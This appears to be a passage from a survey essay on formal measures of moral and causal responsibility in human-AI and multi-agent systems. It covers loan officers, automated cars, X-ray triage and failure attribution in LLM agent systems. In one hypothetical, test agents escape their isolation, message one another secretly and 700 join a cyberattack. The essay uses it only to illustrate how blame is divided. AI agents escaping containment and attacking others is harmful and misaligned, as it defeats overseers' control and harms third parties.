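Suppose a driver supervising an automated car thinks there is a 30% chance of a collision if she leaves the car in control and a 10% chance if she takes over. If she leaves it in control, δ is 0.2. If taking over requires 2 units of effort and N is 10, her blameworthiness is 0.2 × 8/10 = 0.16. If N is 2.5, it is 0.04, and if N is very large, it is close to 0.2.

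Blame also has to depend on what the person would have had to sacrifice to prevent the harm. If Bob could save Tom only by giving up his own life, we don't blame Bob for Tom's death, even though Tom would have lived if Bob had chosen otherwise. But Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that how much a sacrifice should reduce blame is somewhat subjective. In the driver's case, the choice of N, which sets this reduction, can change the result by a factor of nearly five.

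The formula gives a degree of blameworthiness for one outcome at a time. Suppose six people will die if an agent does nothing. If he pulls a lever, five will still die, but the sixth will have only a 20% chance of dying. Leaving cost aside, if he does nothing, his degree of blameworthiness is 0.8 for the sixth death and 0 for each of the other five.

The probabilities can be those the agent should have had, as in Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, so a drunk driver's sincere belief that an accident is unlikely need not reduce his blame. This handles culpable ignorance without the regress, but only because we decide in advance what the agent should have known, and philosophers disagree about that.

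The calculation considers only the situation before the act, so the supervising driver has a blameworthiness of 0.16 whether or not the car then hits anything. Blameworthiness in this sense is therefore only one of three components of moral responsibility, along with actual causation and intention.

### What the agent intended

Intention has to be considered separately because blameworthiness does not depend on it. Suppose someone diverts a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one. Leaving cost aside, she is fully blameworthy for the one death, even though she acted to save the five.

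Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that agents choose whatever has the highest expected utility. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if she would have acted differently had her act made no difference to it. To test this, we fix the outcome as her act would leave it and ask whether some other act would then be at least as good for her. Suppose she pulls a lever to save five people, and one man dies as a result. She intends to save the five, because she would have no reason to pull the lever if they were going to survive anyway. But she would still pull it if the man were going to die anyway, so she doesn't intend his death.

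The test is less decisive in a variant where the side track loops back to the main one and only the man's body can stop the trolley. Here the result depends, as with causation, on which variables the modeller includes. If the model has a single variable for his death, and his death stops the trolley, she intends to kill him. If it has separate variables for the trolley hitting him and for his dying, she intends only that the trolley hit him.

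### Beckers's combined definition

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, starts with three conditions for an agent to be responsible for an outcome: it had control over its act, the act caused the outcome, and it believed it could have avoided responsibility by acting differently. He assumes the first holds and concentrates on the other two. By responsibility he means something weaker than blame, which also depends on how bad the outcome was and what the agent would have had to give up to avoid it.

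The last condition requires the agent to believe that he has an alternative. Jones knows nothing about Black, so he believes he could do otherwise and meets the condition whether or not he really could. This avoids the dispute over Frankfurt's example, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid it in much the same way by working with probabilities.

For the causal condition, Beckers uses his own version of the NESS test, which requires that the act made a counterfactual difference. He rejects two rivals, one of which is the simpler version of the test in Braham and van Hees's 2012 theory of moral responsibility. On Beckers's reading, that version cannot represent a cause that works through intermediate steps, so it fails in cases of preemption like that of Suzy and Billy.

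The other rival is Halpern's 2015 definition, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use. Suppose A loads a gun for B, but B doesn't shoot. C, who shoots only if B doesn't, then kills a prisoner. Under this definition, A's loading of the gun is part of a cause of the death, together with B's failure to shoot. Beckers considers this a mistake, since nobody fired the gun that A loaded.

### Raising the risk or causing the harm

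The three theories differ most on the epistemic condition. Braham and van Hees ask whether the agent failed to minimise the probability of causing the outcome, while Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner ask the same about the probability of the outcome itself. Beckers gives a counterexample to each.

He argues against Braham and van Hees by imagining a bomb with three detonators and two switches, with each switch controlled by a different assassin. The first detonator works if only switch 1 is on, the second if only switch 2 is on, and the third whenever switch 1 is on. The second assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that the first will turn on switch 1. He turns on switch 2, which guarantees an explosion. The first assassin leaves switch 1 off, so switch 2 sets off the bomb.

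The second assassin is plainly responsible, because he knowingly raised the chance of an explosion from 60% to 100% by turning on switch 2. But turning it on causes the explosion only if switch 1 is off, which he thought 40% likely. Leaving it off would have counted as a cause if switch 1 was on, which he thought 60% likely, because the first detonator needs switch 2 to be off. Turning it on therefore minimised the probability that he would cause the explosion, so Braham and van Hees would have to clear him of responsibility.

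Beckers argues against Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner with the example of a firing squad of ten highly trained members. Each is certain that the others will shoot, so each believes his shot makes no difference to the prisoner's chance of dying. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account, all ten therefore have a blameworthiness of 0, and nobody is responsible for the death.

Beckers combines the two conditions and puts the probability of the outcome first. An agent meets his condition if another act would have made the outcome less likely, or if another act would have left it equally likely but made the agent less likely to cause it. The degree of responsibility is:

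d = [P(outcome if a) − P(outcome if a″)] + α × max(0, P(a causes the outcome) − P(a″ causes the outcome))

The act a″ is the one least likely to cause the outcome among the acts that make the outcome least likely. The weight α determines how much causing the outcome matters compared with making it more likely. For the second assassin, the first part is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the second part is 0 because 0.4 − 0.6 is negative. His degree of responsibility is therefore 0.4.

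### One refused loan and two verdicts

The same disagreement arises when a person and a machine decide together. Suppose the bank that lends only if its loan officer and its scoring system both approve collects both verdicts before it decides. The officer rejects a creditworthy applicant out of prejudice, and the system rejects him too. Let p be the officer's estimate, before she decided, of the probability that the system would reject him.

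A refusal is certain if she rejects him and has probability p if she approves him. If we ignore costs, her blameworthiness is 1 − p on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. On Beckers's definition, rejecting him is certain to be a cause of the refusal and approving him is certain not to be, so her degree of responsibility is (1 − p) + α.

| Her probability that the system will reject him | Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | Beckers, if α is 0.5 |
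|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.5 |

Both values fall as she becomes surer of the system's verdict. If she is certain, her blame is zero under the first definition but still at least α under the second.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept the zero. They compare it to voting for a candidate whom the army would have installed anyway, and add that nobody can reasonably be certain of such a thing. That uncertainty doesn't help much, since an officer who is 99% sure the system would have produced the same outcome still gets a blame score of only 0.01. A bank's staff could easily be that sure about a system they work with every day, and they would then get almost no blame for their prejudice.

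They also suggest treating a group as a single agent, and think Chockler and Halpern's measure could help divide the group's blameworthiness among its members. If every fisherman in a fleet expects the others to overfish, each has a low degree of blameworthiness for the collapse of the stocks, but the fleet's degree is close to 1 because together they could have prevented it. For the bank, the group would be the officer and the scoring system, and before dividing the blame we would have to decide whether a scoring system can take a share.

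Beckers's verdict on the officer is more plausible, but his numbers are harder to use. He doesn't give a value for α, and the degree of responsibility can be higher than 1, so it can't be read as a proportion. He also leaves out what the agent would lose by acting differently, because he is defining responsibility and not blame. An officer who would lose her job for approving anyone the system might reject has the same degree of responsibility as one who would lose nothing.

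### Judging each party by what it should have known

In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) object that methods based on actual causation and the Shapley value tend to blame whoever contributes most to a task. They also think we should judge an AI system by the level of knowledge expected of a responsible system, even where real-world probabilities differ.

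Their overall measure follows Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, but applies to a policy instead of a single act. It compares the chance of error when people and AI work together with the chance when people work alone, and reduces the difference if the joint system costs less. Their analysis then sorts individual errors by whether people working alone would have made the same error and whether the AI asked for human help.

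| Would a human alone have made the error? | Did the AI ask for help? | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Yes ("inevitable") | Yes | The human who decided |
| Yes ("inevitable") | No | The AI and whoever designed the mechanism for asking |
| No ("avoidable") | Not considered | The AI and whoever designed the mechanism for asking |

Qi and colleagues tested the overall measure on persuasive letters by 13- and 14-year-old American students about the effects of computers. Two people had scored each letter from 1 to 6, and the researchers replaced one of them with OpenAI's language model GPT-4. They compared the new totals with the correct ones using a measure of agreement that is 1 when two sets of scores match perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. Agreement was 0.478, which they subtracted from 1 to get a blameworthiness of 0.522.

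This measures disagreement, not the increase in the chance of error that their definition requires. Where the two original scorers roughly agreed, the correct total was the sum of their scores, so human grading was right by definition. Any difference between GPT-4 and the person it replaced was then treated as the joint system's error, even if GPT-4 had scored the letter more accurately.

Qi and colleagues' second study used 5,863 chest X-rays, some of which showed pneumonia. A simple neural network diagnosed the images it was confident about and referred the rest to a stronger network, which stood in for a doctor. Accuracy was measured by F1, a score that reflects both missed cases and false alarms. The "doctor" scored 0.896 alone, and the two networks together scored 0.831. Qi and colleagues treat this drop of 0.065 as the blameworthiness of using the joint system.

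Together the networks made 158 errors. The "doctor" would have avoided 73 of them and made the other 85, and the weaker network had flagged only 2 of those 85 for help. Under the rules in the table, the human is responsible for those 2 errors, and the AI and the designer for the other 156.

The standard of expected knowledge makes a difference for the 83 inevitable errors where the network didn't ask for help. Asking would have changed nothing, since the "doctor" would have made the same mistakes. Qi and colleagues still hold the AI and the designer responsible for the wrong diagnoses themselves, because a responsible system should always consider that a person might do better. We also judge that a junior doctor acts badly if she guesses when she should have consulted a colleague, even if the colleague would have guessed the same. But she is to blame for not asking, and it is less clear that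 she is to blame for the wrong diagnosis, which asking would not have prevented.

The rules are also harsh on the human in the other two cases, holding them responsible for errors that were supposedly beyond human ability. Nor do the rules provide for a situation in which the AI refers a case to a doctor and its opinion then misleads her into getting it wrong. She would have been right on her own, so the error counts as avoidable, and the designer is held responsible even though the mechanism worked correctly.

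No real doctor took part, so "inevitable" means only that a second neural network made the same error. The theory calls for probabilities adjusted to what a responsible system should know, but neither study calculates them.

### Can an AI system meet these conditions?

Beckers designed his definition for AI systems, and some existing systems could probably meet it. He treats any act that results from the correct operation of a program as under the system's control. The epistemic condition requires only probabilities for the outcomes of each available act. An automated car would meet all three conditions if it estimated the risk of a collision for each path, took a riskier path than it had to and hit someone. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention similarly requires only probabilities and a utility function. On this functional view, a system has a belief or an intention if some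 part of it functions as a belief or an intention does in a person.

Beckers wants such a definition of responsibility partly so that a system can use it to choose what to do, for example by avoiding acts that would make it responsible for harm. This aim is reasonable whether or not anyone could justly resent the car. His notion of responsibility is weaker than blame, so a car could meet his definition without being blameworthy.

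Finding an intention inside a system can be difficult. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) points out that older symbolic AI agents stored their beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly, so investigators could look them up. Systems based on machine learning contain no such record. The thesis therefore defines intention narrowly, as the state of the world that the agent plans towards, and scores it with an "intention quotient". *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (2026) also proposes measuring functional intentionality, to make AI systems accountable. Measures like these could help investigators distinguish a car that was steering towards a pedestrian from one that failed to detect him, but they can't establish whether the car is a fitting target of blame.

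Others think moral responsibility requires that an agent can answer for its acts. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that responsibility requires agency structured by reasons and commitments, and the capacity to attribute acts to oneself. The paper distinguishes mental states that mean something to the one who has them from "derived intentionality", which users and observers attribute to a system. It also requires a free will that external causes don't fully explain. Many philosophers who believe that determinism is compatible with responsibility would reject this last condition even for people.

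The requirement that an agent can answer for its acts doesn't depend on that condition. In a tradition that goes back to the philosopher P. F. Strawson, being responsible means being a proper object of attitudes such as resentment, indignation and forgiveness. We direct these attitudes at people partly because people, unlike a braking system, can understand a complaint and respond to it by explaining themselves or apologising.

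Language models make the question harder, because they can produce explanations, apologies and promises on request. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses an argument that a model's words refer to things because the model produces them by relating its internal states to the world. The review argues that even if this is right, the model may not mean anything by its words, and it finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the intentionality or agency people ascribe to them.

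An apology alone is therefore poor evidence that a system can answer for what it did. Better evidence would be that the reasons it gave had actually produced its behaviour, and that accepting a criticism changed what it did later. Researchers can investigate both, and the answers may differ between systems and change over time. But a system could meet both conditions without caring that it had done wrong, and those who follow Strawson might reasonably require that it care.

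The choice between the two views affects who can be blamed. The weaker network in the X-ray study could not explain itself or respond to criticism. If responsibility requires those abilities, the network cannot be responsible, and whoever designed the mechanism for asking is the only one left to answer for 156 of the 158 errors. Blaming the designer would require showing that they knew, or should have known, that the network would be confident when it was wrong.

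## How is responsibility traced when many autonomous agents act in sequence?

An early act in a sequence often changes the options available later. In the X-ray study, the weaker network went first, and whenever it was confident, the stronger one never received the image. Later agents may also respond to earlier ones, so we can't tell what would have happened without an early act unless we know what every later agent would have done instead. This problem didn't arise with the two shooters, because they fired at the same moment and neither reacted to the other.

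### Replaying a run with one action changed

*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) is about processes in which several agents act over a series of steps. Each agent sees only part of the situation, and the agents' actions and chance together determine what happens next. An agent's information state is whatever it bases its decision on, and its policy gives the probability of each action in each information state.

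We can't work out from probabilities alone what would have happened in one particular run. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore turn the process into a structural causal model in which chance events are exogenous variables. We can then replay the run with the same values for those variables, change one action, and let the agents follow their policies from there. Different models can fit the same probabilities and still produce different replays, so the result also depends on the choice of model.

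In one example, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water, and his policy is to poison it unless it already contains poison. He poisons it at the first chance and leaves it alone at the second, and the victim dies. If we change only his first act, he poisons the water at the second chance and the victim still dies. We have to change both acts to save the victim, so the but-for cause of death is "poisoning the water and later not poisoning it". Halpern's 2015 definition avoids this result by allowing us to hold the second act fixed as it was, which makes the first act a cause by itself.

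Halpern's definition does worse in the second example. A bodyguard can put an antidote into the victim's water or his wine, and an assassin who is watching poisons whichever drink doesn't have it. The bodyguard puts the antidote in the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If we keep the poison in the wine and move the antidote there, the victim lives, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of the death under the definition. But the bodyguard could not have saved him by choosing the wine, because the assassin would then have poisoned the water.

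Triantafyllou and colleagues start instead from a but-for cause, a minimal set of actions that would all have had to be different for the outcome to change. An action in this set is part of the cause if the agent would have had the same information in the replay as in the actual run. Otherwise it is only a background condition, which they call a contingency. In the first example, the assassin's second act is a contingency because he finds the water clean in the replay. In the second example, only the assassin's act is a cause.

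An agent's degree of responsibility is then a weighted average:

responsibility of i = Σ b_c × (m_c / k_c) ÷ Σ b_c

Here c runs over every combination of a cause, its contingency and the alternative actions that would have changed the outcome. The term m_c is the number of i's actions in the cause, and k_c is the number of actions in the cause and contingency together, excluding i's own actions in the contingency. The modeller chooses the weight b_c.

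A version of Chockler and Halpern's measure has the perverse result that the persistent assassin is less responsible than one who would have gone home after the first chance. It gives the persistent assassin a degree of 1/2, because two of his acts would have to change, and gives the other assassin 1. The new formula gives both of them 1 because it leaves out the agent's own contingencies.

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the definitions on a card game in which two teams of two bid for prizes. One five-round game ended in a draw, and they found 19 combinations of changes that would have let one team win. The weights determined which of that team's two players was more responsible. In half of the runs of longer games, where the two players took 12 actions altogether, Halpern's definition included in a cause at least two actions that the new definition treats as contingencies. Reclassifying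 such actions changed the players' degrees of responsibility by up to 50% to 112% in total, depending on the weights. Because the test used the new definition as its standard, it shows that the choice of definition matters a great deal but doesn't show that the new one is right.

The method requires complete knowledge of the agents' policies and of the chance events, and it searches every alternative. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) reduces the computation with Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on promising alternatives. The problem of unknown policies is harder to solve, because we can't rerun a person, such as a loan officer, in a slightly different situation to see what they would do, as we can with a software agent.

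### Two cars at a snowy junction

Mu and Najib (2026) divide responsibility with the Shapley value in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*. In their example, two automated cars approach a snowy junction from different directions, and each can brake or not. A car that brakes may still fail to stop, with a probability of 20% for car 1 and 60% for car 2. They crash if neither stops.

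To apply the Shapley value, we need to know what each group of cars contributes. Mu and Najib take the probability of a crash if the cars in the group do what they actually did and all the others do whatever makes a crash least likely. Suppose neither car braked:

| Cars that keep to their actual choice | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.12 |
| Car 1 | 0.6 |
| Car 2 | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 |

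Car 1's degree of responsibility is ½ (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ (1 − 0.2) = 0.64, and car 2's is ½ (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ (1 − 0.6) = 0.24. They add up to 0.88, because a risk of 0.12 would have remained if both had braked. Car 1 gets the larger share because its braking would have been more likely to prevent the crash.

If car 2 had no brakes, the same formula would give it a degree of 0 and car 1 a degree of 0.8. The calculation takes each car's abilities at the junction as given, but a car without brakes should not have been out in the snow. To account for that, the model would have to start earlier and include whoever sent the car out.

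Mu and Najib also let agents take responsibility into account when they choose what to do. An agent's utility is:

utility = expected reward − λ × degree of responsibility

where λ sets how much responsibility matters. Suppose car 2 isn't going to brake. Car 1's degree is 0.64 if it doesn't brake either and 0 if it does. With λ at 10, not braking costs car 1 6.4 units of utility, so it should brake unless not braking raises its expected reward by more than that.

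For the case where both cars reason this way, Mu and Najib look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither car can improve on by changing only its own. They report one in which the cars brake with probabilities of 0.42 and 0.625. These figures are doubtful because the formula behind them gives a crash probability of 0 when neither car brakes, when it should be 1. The general approach doesn't rely on these figures, but it depends on λ, which a manufacturer would presumably prefer to keep low. It also assumes that agents choose based only on the current state, with no memory of what the others did before.

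### When nobody could have prevented the outcome alone

A responsibility void is a collective outcome for which no member of the group meets the conditions for responsibility. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, call this a responsibility gap. They hold an agent responsible for a bad outcome only if it had an action that would have prevented the outcome no matter what the others did.

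In one example, two factories share a river where 15 kilograms of pollutant will kill the fish. If each factory has 10 kilograms and both dump it, both are responsible, since either could have saved the fish by holding back. If each has 20 kilograms and they decide at the same time, neither can guarantee that the fish survive, so nobody is responsible when both dump.

On this definition, nobody is responsible even if only one factory dumps, because the other might have dumped too. That is hard to accept, and the ordinary but-for test would easily identify the polluter. Requiring a guarantee makes responsibility voids more common than they need to be.

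Deciding in a fixed order makes the void smaller. Suppose factory B decides second and knows what A did. If A holds back and B dumps, B is responsible because it could have ensured that the fish survived. The void remains only when A dumps. Jiang and Naumov point out that right-of-way rules have a similar effect on the road because they settle which driver decides first.

Knowing the order in which agents acted doesn't always help to trace responsibility, though. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, give the example of American states where a condemned prisoner is spared only if a clemency board and then the governor both agree. If the board refuses, the governor can't save the prisoner. But the board couldn't have guaranteed his survival either, because the governor might have refused. The bank that lends only when its loan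 officer and scoring system both approve has the same structure.

The order in which agents act can also create the opposite problem, diffusion, in which several agents are responsible and each can blame another. In another of Jiang and Naumov's examples, a dance team is disqualified unless Ann and one of the two men, Bob and Charles, wear the same colour. If Ann chooses first, each man can match her, so both are responsible for a failure, but if she chooses last, only she is responsible. They prove that checking a large mechanism for voids or for diffusion is computationally hard, but that checking that it has neither is no harder than checking for diffusion alone.

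One of their cases resembles our automated car's sudden stop. Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light, and a lorry too heavy to stop in time hit him. By their definition, the uncle is responsible because driving on would have prevented the collision, and the lorry driver is not because nothing he could do by then would have prevented it. Most people would want to know why the lorry was so close, but the model starts too late to include the choice that matters, as it does with the car without brakes.

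### Responsibility for the void itself

When nobody is responsible for a harm, somebody may still be responsible for the lack of a responsible party. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility. If factory A dumps first and factory B acts second, A is second-order responsible because B would have been responsible for any harm that followed if A had held back.

A void can remain at the second order too, and then we can look for third-order responsibility. Suppose three factories, each with 20 kilograms, decide in the order A, B, C:

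| What happens | Who is responsible | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Only C dumps | C | First |
| A holds back and B dumps, whatever C does | B | Second |
| A dumps, whatever B and C do | A | Third |

Jiang and Naumov consider n agents who each act once, in a fixed order, knowing all earlier choices. They prove that if some combination of choices avoids the harm, then whenever the harm occurs, at least one agent is responsible at order n or lower. An earlier theorem by Shi, applied to the same setting, guarantees this only at order 2ⁿ − 1, which is 7 for three agents.

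The proof starts with any combination of choices that avoids the harm and works backwards from the last agent. If everyone before the last agent follows that combination, the last agent can prevent the harm and is responsible if it doesn't. The second-to-last agent can therefore ensure that either no harm occurs or somebody is responsible for it. If it fails to ensure this, and nobody has first-order responsibility for the harm, it has second-order responsibility. The same reasoning applies to each earlier agent, back to the first.

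The main alternative is to assign responsibility to the smallest group that could have prevented the harm. If A holds back and both B and C dump, that group is B and C, and each can blame the other. Under higher-order responsibility, only B is responsible, which is clearer but lenient toward C, whose waste would also have killed the fish by itself. A higher order also doesn't mean less fault. When A dumps 20 kilograms into a clean river, it kills the fish, but under the theory A is responsible only at the third order.

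The problem is harder when some of the agents are machines. Suppose the bank's scoring system decides first and wrongly rejects an applicant. The officer can't reverse this, so she isn't responsible. The system is second-order responsible, because if it had approved, the officer would have been responsible for any refusal. The theorem guarantees that some agent is responsible, but that agent may not be a person, so closing a void in this formal sense can still leave a responsibility gap. If the bank has the officer decide first, she is second-order responsible whenever both reject, but the system is still responsible when only it rejects.

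### Finding the faulty agent in a failed task

Engineers face a practical version of these questions with agents built on language models. In a typical system, one agent plans, another searches the web and another checks the answer, taking turns until the task is done. When the answer is wrong, someone has to read the log to find where the error arose.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to automate the task of identifying which agent caused a failure and at which step. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. They call a mistake decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps accordingly, would have made the task succeed. If several mistakes qualify, they choose the earliest.

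This resembles the but-for test but treats later agents differently. Triantafyllou and colleagues let later agents follow their own policies in the replay, so the assassin poisons the water at his second chance. Zhang and colleagues assume that later agents act correctly once the mistake is fixed. A decisive error therefore marks a point where the task could still have succeeded, even if a later agent would have made it fail.

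People also find the judgment hard. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours on the annotations, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their cases. They settled these by discussion, so the answers treated as correct partly reflect the experts' agreement.

The best automated method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. On logs from a hand-built system, the best accuracy for identifying the step was 8.77%. Reasoning models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, did not perform well enough for practical use. These results are a baseline from early 2025 and are weak evidence of what current models can do.

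Many other methods and benchmarks have followed. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) cites several, including methods that turn flat logs into causal graphs. *DCFA* (2026) argues that existing methods rely too much on a language model's own reasoning, which is often shallow and handles long logs badly. It proposes graphing which steps depended on which and analyzing individual chains of dependence more closely. This criticism comes from a paper proposing a competing method, but it is plausible because a mistake may do its damage many steps after it occurs. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accordingly separates the decisive error from the final step, where the failure becomes visible.

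Researchers also disagree about which agents or steps to identify. Suppose a search agent misreads a date, and a checking agent approves the answer and submits it. Under the 2025 definition, the search agent is at fault because its mistake came first. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead identifies the step at which failure became inevitable, which here is the checker's approval. *ASCon* (2026) allows several faulty agents, each with its own faulty steps and kinds of failure, so it could identify both. Accuracy figures based on different definitions can't be compared directly. *ASCon*'s definition is probably the most useful for repairs, since an engineer would want to fix both agents.

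### What the records must contain

All these methods need a log of more than the final answer. *ASCon* represents each step by its position in the sequence, the agent that acted and a text record, such as a message, reasoning, a tool call or the tool's reply. The replays of Triantafyllou and colleagues also require each agent's information state, so the log should show what each agent had seen when it acted. Otherwise, we can't distinguish a checker that ignored a warning from one that never received it.

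A label such as "agent 4" is enough for an engineer debugging a single system. Tracing responsibility beyond that system would require an identifier that also shows which model and instructions the agent was running on, who deployed it and on whose behalf it was acting. Without these details, even a perfect reconstruction of events could end at an agent with no identifiable owner. The identifier also has to stay the same when an agent passes work to another company's system.

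Even complete records don't settle who should answer for a harm. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, discusses academics who review papers with AI. A log can show that a model wrote an objection, but not whether the reviewer understood and could defend it. Ye suggests that institutions identify in advance the judgments that somebody must be able to explain, endorse and correct. The proposal is untested, but it addresses the problem with the bank's scoring system by assigning a person before anything goes wrong.

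### Seven hundred agents and one attack

Responsibility becomes harder to trace when hundreds of agents act together. Suppose a company tests 1,000 agents that are meant to be isolated from one another. The agents find a way to exchange messages, and 700 of them join an attack on another company's computers.

Investigators with complete records could attribute the attack to this group of agents and the company running them, but a log limited to approved channels would contain none of the messages.

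Dividing responsibility among the 700 agents is much harder. Suppose any 100 of them would have been enough to cause the outcome. The outcome is then overdetermined, because removing any single agent would have changed nothing. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each agent 1/601, because 600 others would have had to hold back for that agent's participation to become decisive. Braham and van Hees's measure gives each agent 1/700.

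Such figures treat the agents as interchangeable, but real agents may not be. An agent whose message persuaded fifty others to join contributed more than the agent that joined last. To measure the difference, we would have to replay the run without that message and see which agents still took part. The model would also need to include the 300 agents that didn't join the attack, since their messages may have helped those that did.

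The company's causal role is easier to establish. If it had not run the test, none of these agents would have attacked, so its decision was a but-for cause of the attack however many of them were redundant. Whether the company was at fault depends on further facts, such as whether it should have known that the isolation could fail.

The company might acknowledge the agents as its own and pause further tests. It would then accept that its systems caused the harm and take on some forward-looking responsibility for preventing another, but it would not accept legal liability.

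## Do the measures agree with each other, with ethics and with ordinary judgment?

The measures disagree about as much as they can in this invented case. A valve in a chemical plant closes if either an automatic monitor or a human operator orders it to. The operator always copies the monitor. One day the monitor misses a fault, the operator also leaves the valve open, and the plant explodes. At the time, she estimated the risk of an explosion at 1%.

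The operator's degree of responsibility is 1 under Chockler and Halpern's definition. ResQu gives her a share of 0. Her degree of blameworthiness under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition is at most 0.01. FeAR gives no value because the operator and the monitor are not moving through a shared space.

These values don't contradict one another, because each answers a different question:

- Chockler and Halpern ask how much else would have had to change before her choice decided the outcome. Nothing else would, since her order alone would have closed the valve. The monitor also gets 1.
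- ResQu asks how uncertain her actions remain, over many cases, once we know what the monitor did. Because she always copies it, they aren't uncertain at all.
- Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner ask how much her choice raised the chance of an explosion, judged before she acted. Closing the valve would have cut it from 1% to 0, and any cost of closing it reduces her blame further.
- FeAR asks how far one agent's move narrowed another's safe moves, a question that doesn't arise here.

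Nor do the measures put the same quantity on different scales, as we can see by varying the case:

| Version of the case | Chockler and Halpern | ResQu | Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| She copies the monitor | 1 | 0 | At most 0.01 |
| She ignores the monitor and always tosses a coin | 1 | 1 | At most 0.01 |
| She notices the fault and leaves the valve open on purpose | 1 | 0 | At most 1 |
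| She copies the monitor, and the valve closes only if both order it | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The saboteur in the third row has a ResQu value of 0 because her action still matches the monitor's, as it always has. In the last row, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's value is 0 because she can see that the monitor hasn't given the order, so her own order would achieve nothing.

Part of the disagreement is about which state of knowledge counts. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame for the original operator is 0.01 based on her beliefs before the explosion and 1 based on what she knew afterwards. What she should have known could give a third value. Chockler and Halpern cite Hart and Honoré in noting that different legal theories have treated all three as relevant.

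### What the numbers leave out

None of these formulas can determine whether an act was wrong. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Bob could have shot Tom but does nothing, and Tom goes on living. The blameworthiness formula gives Bob a value of 1 for Tom's survival. Calling this value praise instead would be odd, because it is strange to praise someone for not shooting people. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore measure praise against a default action, usually doing nothing, and give none for an outcome the agent didn't intend. Their formula for blame has no such default, so whoever uses it must already have decided that the outcome was bad.

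Chockler and Halpern say they deliberately left intentions and alternative actions out of their definitions. They have no doubt that President Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But to judge whether dropping the bombs was morally reprehensible, we would also have to consider what else he could have done and what would have followed.

The operator's reasons matter too. She might have left the valve open because she trusted the monitor, or because a shutdown would have cost her a bonus. If her beliefs and the costs were the same in both cases, her scores are also the same. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's separate test for intention can help tell the cases apart, but its result depends on which other acts we compare with hers.

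They illustrate this with someone who can rescue two people and ruin his new shoes, rescue a third person and keep the shoes clean, or do nothing. He rescues the third person. If we compare this choice only with doing nothing, the test implies that he intended to save a life but not to spare his shoes. It implies that he intended both if we also compare his choice with rescuing the two. They suggest that we may want to include whatever society views as the moral choice in the comparison. This is sensible, but it means making a moral judgment before calculating what he intended.

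Duties enter in a similar way. Suppose the plant's rules required the operator to read a pressure gauge every hour, and she had stopped doing it. A colleague whose only job was to log the monitor's orders would get the same scores as she does if he had the same beliefs and could also have closed the valve. Her blameworthiness may be close to 1 if we replace her 1% with the probability she would have assigned after reading the gauge, but someone who knows the plant's rules has to supply that duty.

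The people injured in the explosion may also want an explanation, an apology and some assurance that it won't happen again. A score doesn't determine who owes them these things. The manager who thought one operator was an adequate backup may not appear in the model. We would also think badly of the operator if she refused to tell the injured what she saw, even if her score were 0.

### A partial measure as a screen

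A measure that leaves all this out can still help a company with thousands of shifts on record decide which ones to investigate, since it can't investigate them all. ResQu values near 0, for example, would point to control rooms where operators simply copy the monitor.

The two measures give the operator opposite values for the explosion, but Chockler and Halpern's can reveal the same weakness in the design. On an ordinary day, the monitor detects a fault, and both it and the operator order the valve to close. If she judges independently, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 for the closing, because either order would have been enough. If she copies the monitor, the plant has only one safeguard, and the monitor's degree rises to 1 because she would have done nothing if it had missed the fault.

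George and colleagues also make a modest claim for FeAR. They think that when a car swerves to avoid one vehicle and hits another, the scores, with suitable baselines, could help guide the debate over who was responsible. People would still have to judge the case themselves, but they would have specific scores to discuss.

A screen can also miss serious cases, as a company would if it investigated only operators with high ResQu values and so overlooked the saboteur. To trust a screen, we would need to know how often careful investigators consider the flagged cases serious, and how many serious cases it misses. George and colleagues say that a formal evaluation of FeAR might be necessary later.

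### Drivers who could not take over in time

Another way to test the measures is to compare them with people's judgments. Chockler reports a qualitative match for the degree of responsibility, but human-AI systems raise questions of their own. In 2022, Niek Beckers and colleagues studied how people judge drivers in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*. (He is not the Beckers who proposed the definition of moral responsibility discussed earlier.)

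The researchers recruited 250 licensed drivers online and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. Each participant read one of five versions of a story about a driver called Robyn. Her car drives itself successfully for a long time, then encounters an unfamiliar situation and signals her to take over immediately. She fails to do so, and the car crashes.

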